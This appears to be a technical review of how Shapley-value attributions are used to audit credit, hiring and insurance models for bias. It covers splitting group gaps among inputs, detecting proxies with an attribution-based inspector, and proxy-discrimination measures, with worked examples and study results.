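Attributions are a poor guide to which decisions would change if the sensitive attributes did. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) used Adult as a stand-in for hiring data, reset sex, race and age group to the values of the advantaged groups, and looked for the decisions that this reversed. The protected attributes' share of the total attribution identified those decisions worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.265, while the size of the change in score had an AUC of 0.963. A person far below the threshold can have a large share and still get the same decision after the reset,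 whereas a small effect can change the decision for someone near the threshold. The comparison favored the change in score, which came from the same reset that defined the reversals, but an auditor who resets the attributes and reruns the model has that number anyway.

Shapley values are better than the direct check for comparing gender with the other inputs and for finding joint effects. Suppose a lender approves all men and everyone with a high income. Half of the applicants are men, and half have a high income, independently of gender. Changing the gender of a man with a high income makes no difference, because his income is enough for approval. But his Shapley value for gender is +1/8, the same as for income, since either would have been enough. The direct check detects this lender's use of gender only in applicants with low incomes.

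The two kinds of result can look very different for the same model. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports mean absolute SHAP values for a neural network trained on Adult. Age ranked second (0.690 in log-odds), behind education (0.891). Altering the protected attributes changed the prediction for 96.0% of 500 people, which a reader could not guess from the ranking alone. That figure covers changes to age, race, sex and country, so it is not comparable with the 8% estimated above for gender alone.

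Neither method detects proxies. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that whenever a proxy can reveal the protected attribute with certainty in some context, two models can be built that make the same decision for every real person, yet one fails the direct check and the other passes. In the paper's German credit data, for example, every applicant for a car loan is a man. A model can favour car-loan applicants without reading the gender column, so changing the recorded gender will not alter any decision. The census network whose attribution for sex fell to zero while its predictions stayed nearly the same has this problem in practice.

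## Splitting a gap between groups among the inputs

An auditor who finds a gap between two groups' average outputs can work out which inputs it comes from using attributions she already has. For each input, she averages the attributions within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

A person's attributions add up to her output minus the average output for the background sample. Write φᵢ(x) for the attribution of input i and c for that average. Then

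f(x) = c + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φₙ(x)

Since c is the same for everyone, it drops out when the auditor averages both sides within each group and subtracts:

E(f(X) | A = 0) − E(f(X) | A = 1) = Σ [ E(φᵢ(X) | A = 0) − E(φᵢ(X) | A = 1) ]

The left side is the demographic parity gap, and each term on the right is one input's share of it. If the gap is positive, inputs with positive shares widen it and inputs with negative shares narrow it. The auditor has to use the same background sample for both groups, because otherwise c would not cancel.

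In a linear model with interventional Shapley values, an input's share of the gap is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that input. Model B charges base − x₁ − 0.6x₂. With non-white applicants as group 0, the average postcode score is −0.6 for group 0 and 0.6 for white applicants, so the postcode's share is −0.6 × (−0.6 − 0.6) = 0.72 points, the whole gap. Salary has a larger weight, but its share is zero because both groups have the same average salary.

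### How the background sample affects the split

The background sample makes no difference to these shares in a linear model, but it can when inputs interact. Suppose a lender adds 20 points to the score of anyone who owns a home and also has a steady job. Half of the applicants are women. All of the men and none of the women own a home, and half of each gender have a steady job. Men therefore score 10 points more on average. The split depends on whose records fill in the missing inputs:

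| Background sample | Share of home ownership | Share of steady job |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 | 0 |
| Only applicants without a steady job | 5 | 5 |
| Only applicants with a steady job | 15 | −5 |

The shares always add up to 10. But a company that supplied a background sample containing only people without steady jobs could shift half of the gap onto an input that is equally common among men and women. This is another reason for the auditor to draw the sample herself.

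### A value function for the gap

Begley and colleagues get the same numbers in a different way. Instead of splitting each person's output and then comparing the groups, they define a new quantity whose average is the gap, and split that. They multiply each output by a weight that depends on the person's group:

gₐ(x) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

where p(a) is the proportion of people who belong to group a. Outputs count positively in group 0 and negatively in group 1. The weight always follows the person's true group, even when the auditor replaces the recorded attribute while filling in inputs.

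For any one person the weight is therefore a constant. Because Shapley values are linear, the attributions of g are that constant times the attributions of f. When the auditor averages them over everyone, p(a) cancels:

Σ p(a) × [(−1)ᵃ / p(a)] × E(φᵢ(X) | A = a) = E(φᵢ(X) | A = 0) − E(φᵢ(X) | A = 1)

where the sum runs over the two groups. In Model B the weights are +2 and −2, and the postcode's average attributions are +0.36 and −0.36. The result is ½ × 2 × 0.36 + ½ × (−2) × (−0.36) = 0.72, as before.

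The two methods agree only if they use the same background sample and the same output scale. Begley and colleagues split gaps in probability, whereas the simulations below use log-odds, so the two sets of shares are not comparable.

### Simulated credit data

Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's developers, proposed the subtraction method in 2020. The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies it to simulated loans, where the source of every gap is known.

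The simulation creates 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Each has four hidden characteristics: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. Each characteristic is a random number between 0 and 1, and the 40% of applicants with the lowest product of the four numbers default. The model receives only four imperfect signs of these characteristics, which are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex affects none of this, so any systematic gap between women and men must come from an error that the simulation adds.

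| Scenario | Added error | Predicted risk of women compared with men | Inputs responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Same | None |
| B | Records understate women's income by up to $30,000 | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Records omit up to two late payments per woman | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Training data omit some of the women's defaults | Same | None |
| E | As in D, but the model also sees a "brand X" purchase score that is correlated with sex | Lower | Brand X score |
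| F | As in E, and records understate women's job history | Same | Brand X score (lowers women's risk), job history (raises it) |
| G | As in F, but the model also sees sex | Lower | Sex (lowers women's risk), job history (raises it) |

In scenarios B and C, the split identifies the faulty input and the direction of its effect. An input's share can also be estimated more precisely than the whole gap, because it leaves out variation in the other inputs. For example, with 400 applicants of each race, the 95% confidence interval in Model B is 0.72 ± 0.07 for the postcode's share and 0.72 ± 0.15 for the whole gap, because salaries also vary.

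In scenarios D and E the error is in the training labels. The model in D has no input from which it could learn that women appear to default less, so there is no gap. The model in E can learn this from the brand X score, so a gap appears, and the split attributes it to that score even though the score was measured correctly.

In scenario F the two errors cancel in the average, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would find nothing. But a woman who doesn't shop at brand X still gets a worse credit score than she should, because the error in her job history counts against her and she has no brand X purchases to offset it.

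These scenarios are an easy test of the method because the model is a sum of 500 decision trees that each use only one input. The inputs therefore cannot interact, and the background sample cannot affect how the gap is divided among them.

### Separating biased labels from biased inputs

Scenario G adds sex to the inputs and retrains the model. The share of the gap that brand X had in scenario F moves to sex, while job history keeps its share. Brand X helped to predict the labels only by revealing sex, so it no longer improves the predictions once sex is an input. The SHAP tutorial concludes that brand X's share came from biased labels and job history's from a biased input.

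The same thing happens in the loan example when Model B is retrained with race as an input, which produces Model A. The postcode's share falls from 0.72 to zero, and race has a share of 2 points. This split is correct because the whole gap comes from the clerks' past decisions. Adding race widens the gap, but that does no harm as long as the lender uses the retrained model only for diagnosis. This test requires the training data.

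She should look at which inputs lose their shares, and not treat the share of sex as a measure of label bias. Suppose men and women earn the same and the repayment data are accurate, but the records understate every woman's income by $5,000. A model with sex as an input can learn to add the $5,000 back. Reported income then lowers women's scores, sex raises them by the same amount, and the gap is zero. Sex has a large share even though the labels are unbiased, because the model uses it to correct the income figures.

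### Mismeasured income or a real difference

Scenario B looks the same to the auditor whether records understate women's income or women really earn less. SHAP attributes the gap to reported income in both cases, and the tutorial says that SHAP alone cannot distinguish the two.

If the income records are wrong, correcting them makes the model more accurate and reduces the gap. If women really earn less, even a perfect model would have a gap, and the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk.

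Reliable repayment data can help show whether women's incomes are actually lower than men's or the records understate them. If the records understate women's incomes, women should default less often than men with the same reported income, because they actually earn more. If the difference is real, the two groups should default about equally often at the same reported income, provided nothing else differs between them.

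### Hiding a share but not the gap

Begley and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide a model's dependence on sex. They trained a small neural network on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the recorded sex changed.

The retrained network no longer depended on sex, and sex's share of the gap fell to zero. But its predictions matched the original network's on over 98% of the test cases, and it was just as accurate. The gap between men and women shrank by less than 5%, from 0.193 to 0.184. The shares of marital status and relationship (which has values such as "husband" and "wife") grew instead.

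An input's share of the gap depends on how the model calculates its output. When inputs are correlated, many calculations give nearly the same results, so a developer can move a share from one input to another while barely changing the outputs. The total gap depends only on the outputs and on who belongs to which group, so the developer has to change the outputs to reduce it.

However, the developer may be able to change the outputs without changing any decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a 51% probability of repayment and every woman 49%, and the lender approves everyone above 50%. The gap is 2 percentage points in average probability but 100 points in approval rate. Begley and colleagues split the gap in average probability, which equals the gap in decisions only if the classifier makes each decision at random with the predicted probability. An auditor of a lender with a fixed threshold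 should therefore split the gap in decisions as well.

### Shares of accuracy and the effect of a correction

Begley and colleagues also split the network's accuracy among the inputs, measuring accuracy by the probability the network gave to each person's true income class. Marital status contributed most to accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap. They suggest weighing both contributions when deciding whether an input is legitimate. But a large contribution to accuracy does little to justify using an input if the labels reflect past discrimination, as the clerks' rates do in the loan example.

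They then made the original network fairer by training a second network and adding its output to the first's. Since Shapley values are linear, the shares for the original and the correction add up to the shares for the corrected model. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other inputs, so the gap is small. A check for direct use would detect that the model uses sex to compensate. The version of Model B that adjusts rates by 0.36 points according to race works the same way. The postcode's share stays at 0.72, and race offsets it with a share of −0.72.

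### Gaps among people with the same outcome

The method extends to equalised odds, which compares people with the same true outcome. The auditor computes the averages only for people with outcome y, and input i's share becomes

E(φᵢ(X) | A = 0, Y = y) − E(φᵢ(X) | A = 1, Y = y)

She does this once for people who repaid and once for people who defaulted. Begley and colleagues change only the weight, which uses each group's proportion among people with outcome y, and the final average, which covers only those people. For conditional demographic parity, they group people by permitted inputs instead of by outcome.

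An input's share of the gap can depend heavily on which applicants are compared. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of monthly income. Men earn on average $600 a month more than women among all applicants, but only $100 more among those who repay. Income then accounts for 1.2 points of the gap among all applicants, but only 0.2 points of the gap among those who repay.

These shares are only as reliable as the outcome data, which a lender lacks for the people it rejected. If the records omit some women's defaults, as in scenario D, the auditor will count those women as good borrowers.

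Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, study how such gaps change with the decision threshold. They train a new model on every subset of the inputs, measure each model's gap, and compute Shapley values from these gaps. They keep ten inputs from the Adult dataset, which give 1,023 non-empty subsets, and train a model on each subset five times for cross-validation. They leave the sensitive attribute out of training.

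Among people in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, Pelegrina and colleagues found that the models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants at every threshold. Raising the threshold from the usual 50% to 80% nearly closed this gap, although it probably also made the model miss more people who did reoffend. Age contributed most to the gap. Among defendants under 25, 66% reoffended and 70% were Black, compared with 24% and 42% among those over 45. Pelegrina and colleagues call age a source of racial bias, but these figures are also consistent with age predicting reoffending within each race, in which case it would not be merely a stand-in for race.

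In the Adult dataset, marital status and relationship contributed most to the difference in error rates between men and women, and removing both inputs reduced that difference. In the law school data, the admission test score contributed most to the racial gap in predicted success on the bar exam, but the predictions hardly differed between men and women.

This method retrains the model for every subset of inputs, so it describes what models could learn from the data, not how a particular trained model produces its gap between groups.

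### Testing whether a share is significant

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds significance tests. It applies Shapley values twice, first to the groups and then to the inputs.

In the first stage the players are men and women. The value v of a coalition is some measure of the classifier's performance for its members, divided by what random guessing would achieve, and the empty coalition has value zero. With two players, the Shapley value of men is

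φ(men) = ½ [ v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women) ]

and that of women is the same with the last two terms swapped. The difference between them is v(men) − v(women). So the first stage is the ordinary gap on another scale, and the test for it is the standard test for comparing two proportions.

The second stage divides each group's value among the inputs. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop the missing inputs instead of filling them in, so their shares will generally differ from SHAP's. They test each input by dividing the difference between its contributions to the two groups by the standard error of that difference. The standard error allows for correlation between the two contributions.

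They tried this on Adult with a combination of five types of classifier and four inputs. Their measure was the true positive rate, the proportion of actual high earners whom the classifier recognises, and they took 50% as the rate for random guessing. The difference between men and women was 0.482 on their scale. Multiplying by 50 converts it to 24 percentage points:

| Input | Share of the gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
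|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 18 to 25 |
| Hours worked per week | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Years of education | 3 | −2 to 8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −22 to −8 |
| Total | 24 | 20 to 28 |

Age and working hours widened the gap, marital status narrowed it, and the share of education was not significant.

The result for marital status is surprising, since marital status widened the gap in both of the other studies of Adult. Begley and colleagues measured a different gap, in average predictions for everyone. Pelegrina and colleagues included the true positive rate, but they combined it with the false positive rate and gave their models more inputs, including relationship, which largely duplicates marital status. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. An auditor therefore can't assume that an input widening the gap in one model will also widen it in another trained on the same dataset.

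Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other rules for dividing a total among players, which share some of the Shapley value's properties but weight the coalitions differently. They counted an input as contributing to the gap if at least three of the five rules gave a significant result, which was true of age, working hours and marital status. The solidarity value gave a significant share for education but not for marital status. Testing all five rules took about eight minutes on a 56-core machine, while a bootstrap of 1,000 resamples took well over an hour for each rule.

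Knowing how much an input contributes to each group separately can help a company decide what to change. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compare an input that helps both groups, but helps men more, with one that helps men and harms women. Reducing the first input's influence would close the gap by making both groups worse off, while reducing the second's would help women. In the census data, age raised men's value by 0.424 and had almost no effect on women's (−0.006), so reducing its influence might mainly hurt men.

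They also applied a standard correction that equalises error rates, after which the gap was no longer significant (0.047, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.122). Their figures imply that the classifier recognised about 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women before the correction, and 69% and 66% after it. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the classifier recognised fewer high-earning men. An auditor should report each group's rate as well as the gap and its shares, which don't show this on their own.

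### Differences that averages miss

Mougan and colleagues point out that Lundberg's method compares only the groups' means. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives a counterexample in which every share is zero but the groups get different outputs. The model is f = X₁ − X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. People belong to group Z = 1 if their two inputs are equal, and to group Z = 0 otherwise. With the whole population as the background sample, there are four equally common cases:

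| X₁ | X₂ | Group Z | Output | Attribution of X₁ | Attribution of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +½ | −½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +½ | +½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

The average output is zero in both groups, so there is no gap to split among the inputs. The average attribution of each input is also zero in both groups. The individual outputs still differ between the groups, since everyone in group 1 has an output of 0 and everyone in group 0 has a nonzero output.

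Comparing the full distribution of each attribution, one input at a time, doesn't help either. In both groups, the attribution of X₁ is +½ for half of the members and −½ for the other half, and the same is true of X₂. The groups differ only in that the two attributions have opposite signs in group 1 and the same sign in group 0, so the auditor has to test all of the attributions jointly to detect the difference.

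As with the groups that scored ±1 and ±2, splitting the gap in decisions instead of scores can reveal the difference. If a lender approves outputs above 0.5, it approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. The gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points, and X₁ and X₂ each have a share of 25 points. This works only because the groups' approval rates differ at this threshold. With a threshold of −0.5, the lender would favour group 1, and with a threshold of −2 it would approve everyone.

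Another option is to replace the difference in means with a measure that compares whole distributions. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one group's outputs would have to move to match the other group's distribution. The paper separates upward from downward movements, then attributes the result to the inputs. In the counterexample, half of group 1 would have to move up by 1 and half down by 1. The distance is therefore 1, with ½ in each direction, while the difference in means is zero because the two movements cancel.

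Researchers have also tried to explain unfairness without Shapley values. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) reports that most such work uses counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to a person's inputs that would reverse a decision. A group's burden is the average size of that change among its rejected members. Two groups with equal approval rates can have very different burdens, for example if most rejected men narrowly missed the threshold and most rejected women were far below it.

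## Detecting proxies when the sensitive attribute has been left out

Lenders, insurers and employers usually leave race out of their models' inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The interventional attribution of race is then zero by construction, and an auditor can't test the model directly by changing an applicant's race. She has to check whether the attributions of the other inputs are associated with race, using data on applicants' race obtained separately.

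### Correlation and proxy use

Correlation with race or gender does not make an input a proxy. Model A ignores the postcode, and lifting ability presumably helps a moving company even among people of the same gender. Model B uses the postcode because it reveals race, and a model trained without race can end up doing this even if nobody intends it. Write μ(x, d) for the expected outcome of a person with inputs x who belongs to group d. The prediction from x alone with the smallest expected squared error is

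μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. The factor P(d | x) is the probability of belonging to group d given the inputs, so an accurate model in effect guesses each person's race.

In the loan example, the best prediction of the clerks' rate is base − x₁ − 0.73 when the postcode score is 1, where most applicants are white, and base − x₁ + 0.73 when the score is −1. Model B's term −0.6x₂ is the best straight-line approximation to this pattern.

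*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) states that proxy discrimination requires both that the inputs be associated with the sensitive attribute and that the expected outcome differ between groups among people with the same inputs. If the clerks had charged both races the same, μ(x, d) would not depend on d, and the probabilities would drop out of the formula however well the postcode predicted race.

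### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Mougan and colleagues test for unequal treatment by training a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to guess people's group from their attributions. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the records into three parts. The first is for training the model, so an auditor of a finished model doesn't need it.
2. Compute attributions for everyone in the second part, leaving out the attribution of the sensitive attribute if there is one.
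3. Train the inspector on these attributions to predict each person's group.
4. Apply the inspector to the third part and calculate its AUC.
5. Test whether the AUC exceeds 0.5. Mougan and colleagues use the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares the ranks of the two groups' scores without assuming that the scores have the same spread in both.
6. If it does, find out which attributions the inspector relies on.

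The AUC threshold is 0.5 because no classifier can exceed it if the attributions are independent of the group. The best possible guess is then the same for everyone, which gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier can't do systematically worse, since reversing its answers would then give an AUC above 0.5. Accuracy would be less convenient. If 90% of applicants are white, a classifier that always answers "white" is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is still 0.5.

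The test needs no data on outcomes such as repayment, so Mougan Navarro proposes it for monitoring models in use, when new applicants have arrived but their outcomes are not yet known.

Mougan and colleagues used simulated data to check that the inspector responds to a model's use of a proxy, and not just to the proxy's correlation with the group. They generated 10,000 records with three inputs, and only the third was correlated with the group. When the outcome depended on all three inputs, the inspector's AUC rose as that correlation increased. When the outcome depended only on the first two, the AUC stayed near 0.5, although a classifier trained on the raw inputs could still tell the groups apart.

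This test works only with interventional Shapley values. Conditional values give the postcode an attribution in Model A even though the model ignores it, and an inspector trained on that attribution would have an AUC of 0.86. The choice between interventional and conditional values matters less when the model uses nearly all its inputs and race is not among them. Mougan and colleagues found an AUC of 0.736 with both kinds of value in a linear model of income without a race input.

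### What a pass proves

If a model's attributions are jointly independent of the group, the model satisfies demographic parity, because the attributions add up to the output minus a constant. But a model can satisfy demographic parity even when its attributions depend on the group. One example is the model that adds two inputs whose distributions are swapped between the groups. An inspector that predicts the group from this model's outputs alone would have an AUC of 0.5, but one that uses the attributions has an AUC of almost 1.

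An AUC of 0.5 does not prove independence, since the inspector may be too simple. In the counterexample X₁ − X₂, the groups differ only in whether the two attributions have the same sign. A decision tree can learn this rule and separate the groups perfectly, but a logistic regression adds up weighted attributions and cannot do better than 0.5. On real data, logistic regression sometimes does better. For one income model, Mougan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 with logistic regression and 0.63 with a single decision tree. An auditor should therefore try several types of inspector, choose one using only the second part of the data, and test it once on the third.

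### Results on US census data

Mougan and colleagues applied the test to four prediction tasks using 2014 census records from California. They trained models made of many decision trees and used logistic regression as the inspector. For nine pairs of racial groups, they compared the test with a classifier given only the model's output.

| Prediction task | AUC from attributions | AUC from outputs | Pair with the largest difference |
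|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.71 | Other and mixed: 0.71 against 0.59 |
| Employment | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.61 | Other and Black: 0.74 against 0.52 |
| Commute of over 20 minutes | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.57 | Asian and Black: 0.68 against 0.50 |
| Same address as a year ago | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.57 | Asian and mixed: 0.75 against 0.51 |

When people in the income task were assigned to groups at random, the inspector's AUC was 0.501, about the 0.5 expected by chance, so it did not detect differences where there were none.

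In the address task, the model's predictions for Asian and mixed-race people were nearly indistinguishable but were based on different inputs. We would expect attributions to separate groups somewhat better than the output does, since they contain all of its information and more, but the difference is striking for several pairs of groups.

Education contributed most to unequal treatment in the income task, and hours worked contributed less. Ancestry was prominent in the address task, which is a clear warning because ancestry is a close proxy for race.

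### A test of use, not of size

In Model B, salary's attribution carries no information about race. The postcode's attribution is −0.6x₂, and the postcode score is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.8 around 0.6 for white applicants and −0.6 for non-white applicants. The best inspector therefore has an AUC of

Φ(1.2 / (0.8 × √2)) ≈ 0.86

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. From the interest rates alone, the AUC would be only 0.68, because differences in salary obscure the effect of the postcode.

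Suppose the lender cuts the postcode's weight to a hundredth of its value, so that the rate is base − x₁ − 0.006x₂. The gap between the races falls from 0.72 to 0.0072 percentage points, or from $72 to 72 cents a year on a $10,000 loan. The inspector's AUC is still 0.86, because dividing everyone's attribution by 100 does not change their order. It would drop to 0.5 only if the weight were exactly zero, which is rare for a fitted weight.

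So the AUC in this example measures how well postcodes reveal race, which depends on where people live and not on how much the lender charges them for it. A failed test is good evidence that a model uses an input associated with race, but an AUC of 0.86 doesn't show that the discrimination is severe. To find the size of the effect, the auditor should also split the gap among the inputs.

The same problem affects the last step of the procedure, in which the auditor identifies the responsible inputs. Mougan and colleagues suggest reading them off the coefficients of a linear inspector. For a linear model with independent inputs, they show that an input's coefficient is approximately

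Cov(X, Z) / (β Var(X))

where Z is the group and β is the weight that the audited model gives to the input. Because β is in the denominator, the coefficient grows as the model uses the input less. In Model B the postcode's coefficient is −1, and after the cut it is −100. The auditor can avoid this by rescaling each attribution to the same standard deviation before training the inspector, or by leaving out one attribution at a time and noting how far the AUC falls. Rescaling has a second benefit. Many programs for logistic regression penalise large coefficients by default, so they may partly overlook an attribution that varies very little.

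### When groups differ for legitimate reasons

More fundamentally, a model can fail the test without using any proxy. Suppose a lender charges base − x₁, so that only salary affects the charge, and white applicants' salaries are on average one standard deviation higher. Salary's attribution then differs between the races, and the inspector's AUC is 0.76.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis by one of the test's inventors, says that if an inspector beats chance, "it proves that the model is treating groups differently". That claim is too strong for this lender, which applies the same salary rule to everyone. Mougan and colleagues' illustration has the same weakness. They present blind peer review as a model of equal treatment, and compare authors from Germany and the United Kingdom. If the papers from one country were better on average, the contribution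 of quality would differ between the countries, and perfectly blind reviewers would fail the test.

The natural reply is to compare only people who are alike in the inputs that ought to matter. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, make this their definition of a fair explanation. Write φ for a person's attributions, R for the task-relevant inputs and A for the sensitive attribute. They require that

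P(φ | R = r, A = 0) = P(φ | R = r, A = 1) for every r

which they call conditional invariance. If salary is the only task-relevant input, the auditor can divide applicants into narrow salary bands and run the inspector within each band. The lender that uses only salary now passes, because people with the same salary have the same attributions. Model B still fails with an AUC of 0.86, because its applicants' postcodes differ by race at every salary.

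The thesis describes CONDOR, a related test for rankings that needs only the outputs. It tests whether the part of the ranking that the legitimate inputs can't predict is associated with the part of the sensitive attribute that they can't predict.

According to Popoola and Sheppard, existing measures of explanation fairness are partial versions of conditional invariance. Some compare only the average quality of explanations in each group, without controlling for anything. Another matches similar people from different groups and compares their attributions. A third switches each person's sensitive attribute and holds the other inputs fixed, but a model that never receives the attribute will always pass this test, even if it relies on proxies.

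Conditional invariance requires the auditor to decide which inputs are task-relevant. Popoola and Sheppard define these as all inputs except the sensitive attribute "and its proxies", so she would have to know the proxies before she could test for them. If she counted the postcode as relevant, she would compare only people with the same salary and postcode, and Model B would pass. Any model that never receives the sensitive attribute passes if every input counts as relevant. As with resolving variables, she should settle the list of relevant inputs before she sees the attributions and justify it on grounds other than the data.

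Popoola and Sheppard also argue that an auditor who can only query a model can never certify that the model is fair. They prove this by imagining a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. The argument is sound, but it applies less strongly to an auditor who has the model file and has checked that it reproduces past decisions.

### Distance from an admissible price

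Conditional invariance does not explain why an input is useful. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, address this by measuring how far a company's prices are from prices that could not have involved guessing anyone's group. Andreas Tsanakas of City St George's, University of London, worked on both this measure and the one by Abootalebi and colleagues.

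They start from the formula for μ(x) above. Guessing enters because the weights P(d | x) change with the person's inputs. A price with fixed weights avoids this, and so does a flat price that is the same for everyone. Lindholm and colleagues therefore call a price free of proxy discrimination if it has the form

c + Σ v_d μ(x, d)

where c is a constant and the weights v_d are the same for everyone, are not negative and add up to at most 1. The proxy discrimination of any price π is its squared distance from the closest price of this form, divided by the variance of π:

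PD(π) = min E[ (π(X) − c − Σ v_d μ(X, d))² ] / Var(π(X))

PD lies between 0 and 1. The auditor needs past outcomes and people's groups to estimate μ(x, d), but she does not need to know how the company calculated its prices.

For the loans, the clerks' past rates take the place of μ(x, d). These were base − x₁ − 1 and base − x₁ + 1, so the admissible rates are a constant minus v times salary, with v between 0 and 1. The one closest to Model B is base − x₁. Model B differs from it by −0.6x₂, which has a variance of 0.36. Model B's rates have a variance of 1.36, so PD is 0.36 / 1.36, or about 0.26.

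The table compares the measures for Model B and three other lenders. The redlining lender charges base − x₁ − x₂, the same formula its clerks used before it had a model.

| Lender | Average gap | Inspector's AUC | AUC at equal salaries | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Postcode weight cut to a hundredth | 0.0072 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00004 |
| Salary only, with salaries that differ by race | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
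| Redlining | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |

PD falls as the effect gets smaller, and it is zero for the lender that uses only salary. But it is also zero for the redlining lender, whose past rates depended on the postcode and did not differ by race within a postcode. A model trained on those rates does not need to infer race to fit them. If the outcomes used to estimate μ(x, d) are the product of discrimination, PD can count that discrimination as a legitimate cost.

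PD can also be high when there is no proxy. A lender that set interest rates by lottery would have a PD of 1, because its rates would be unrelated to expected costs. Lindholm and colleagues accept this because they consider such price differences undesirable anyway, but the differences are not evidence that the lender is guessing applicants' race. Errors in estimating μ(x, d) can raise PD in the same way. The auditor should therefore check whether the difference between the actual and the admissible price varies by group. In Model B, the difference averages −0.36 for white applicants and +0.36 for non-white applicants.

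### Splitting the distance among the inputs

Shapley values come in when the auditor wants to know which inputs are responsible. Let Λ be the difference between the actual price and the closest admissible one. Lindholm and colleagues define the value of a set of inputs S as the variance in Λ that those inputs can explain:

w(S) = Var( E(Λ | X_S) )

The Shapley values of w, divided by the variance of the price, add up to PD. In Model B, Λ depends only on the postcode, which is independent of salary, so the postcode receives all of the 0.26. Because w uses conditional averages, an input that the model did not use would also receive a share if it were correlated with the postcode.

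They applied the measure to a large insurer's car policies from around the turn of the century, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 policy-years. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity in five coded groups but did not use it in pricing. One group, code 1, had 0.36 claims per policy-year, while the others had between 0.23 and 0.26. Lindholm and colleagues compared three sets of prices that they had calculated with neural networks:

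| Price | Share of price variance between ethnic groups | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 8.9% | 0.92% |
| Does not use ethnicity | 6.4% | 0.28% |
| Averages over ethnicities with fixed weights | 5.3% | 0 |

The middle column measures the demographic parity gap for more than two groups, as the variance of the groups' average prices divided by the variance of all prices. This share is 6.4% for the prices that leave out ethnicity and 5.3% for prices that cannot involve guessing it, so most of the difference between the groups comes from how they differ in age, vehicles and other risk factors, not from proxies. PD can also be positive when there is no gap. For example, a lender whose white applicants earn more could raise rates in wealthy postcodes just enough to make the groups' average rates equal.

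A PD of 0.28% is small, but the effect was concentrated on a few people, mainly young drivers in code 1. The input that contributed most, which the insurer kept anonymous, had one level that covered 17% of code 1 and less than 2% of every other group. Given the group sizes, roughly two-thirds of the drivers at that level belonged to code 1, which made up 9% of the portfolio. Some of them had a predicted claim frequency that exceeded the closest admissible one by up to 0.06 a year, about a quarter of the portfolio average of 0.25. A portfolio-wide figure can hide this, so the auditor should also look at Λ for individuals.

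Lindholm and colleagues conclude that two inputs reduce proxy discrimination because their Shapley values are negative, but this is doubtful. The exact Shapley values of w cannot be negative, because learning one more input can never lower the variance that a set of inputs explains. The negative values probably come from the approximation, which used KernelSHAP and a neural network to estimate the conditional averages.

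### Direct and proxy effects as slopes

Abootalebi and colleagues measure something more local, namely how a price changes when one input changes slightly. They separate the two places where x appears in the formula for μ(x):

ν(x, x′) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x′)

Changing an input in x but not in x′ gives its direct effect on expected costs. Changing it only in x′ gives its proxy effect, because only the guess about the person's group changes. The two effects add up to the full slope of the price. With two groups, the proxy effect of input i is

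(slope of P(d = 1 | x) in input i) × (μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0))

which is zero unless the input carries information about the group and the expected outcome differs between the groups.

If a lender charges exactly μ(x), the curve that Model B approximates, the postcode's direct effect is zero because the clerks ignored it. Its proxy effect is −0.94 points per unit at a postcode score of 0 but −0.08 at a score of 2. The effect is smaller there because 98% of applicants are white, so a slightly higher score adds almost no information about race.

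The slopes can reveal proxy effects that PD misses. Lindholm and colleagues use an example in which the expected cost is 0.5 + X + D, where X is a risk factor between 0 and 1, and D is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The table shows what happens when the probability of belonging to the costlier group rises or falls with X:

| Probability that D = 1 | Price without D | Direct effect of X | Proxy effect of X | PD |
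|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 + 2X | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 − 0.5X | 1.25 + 0.5X | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

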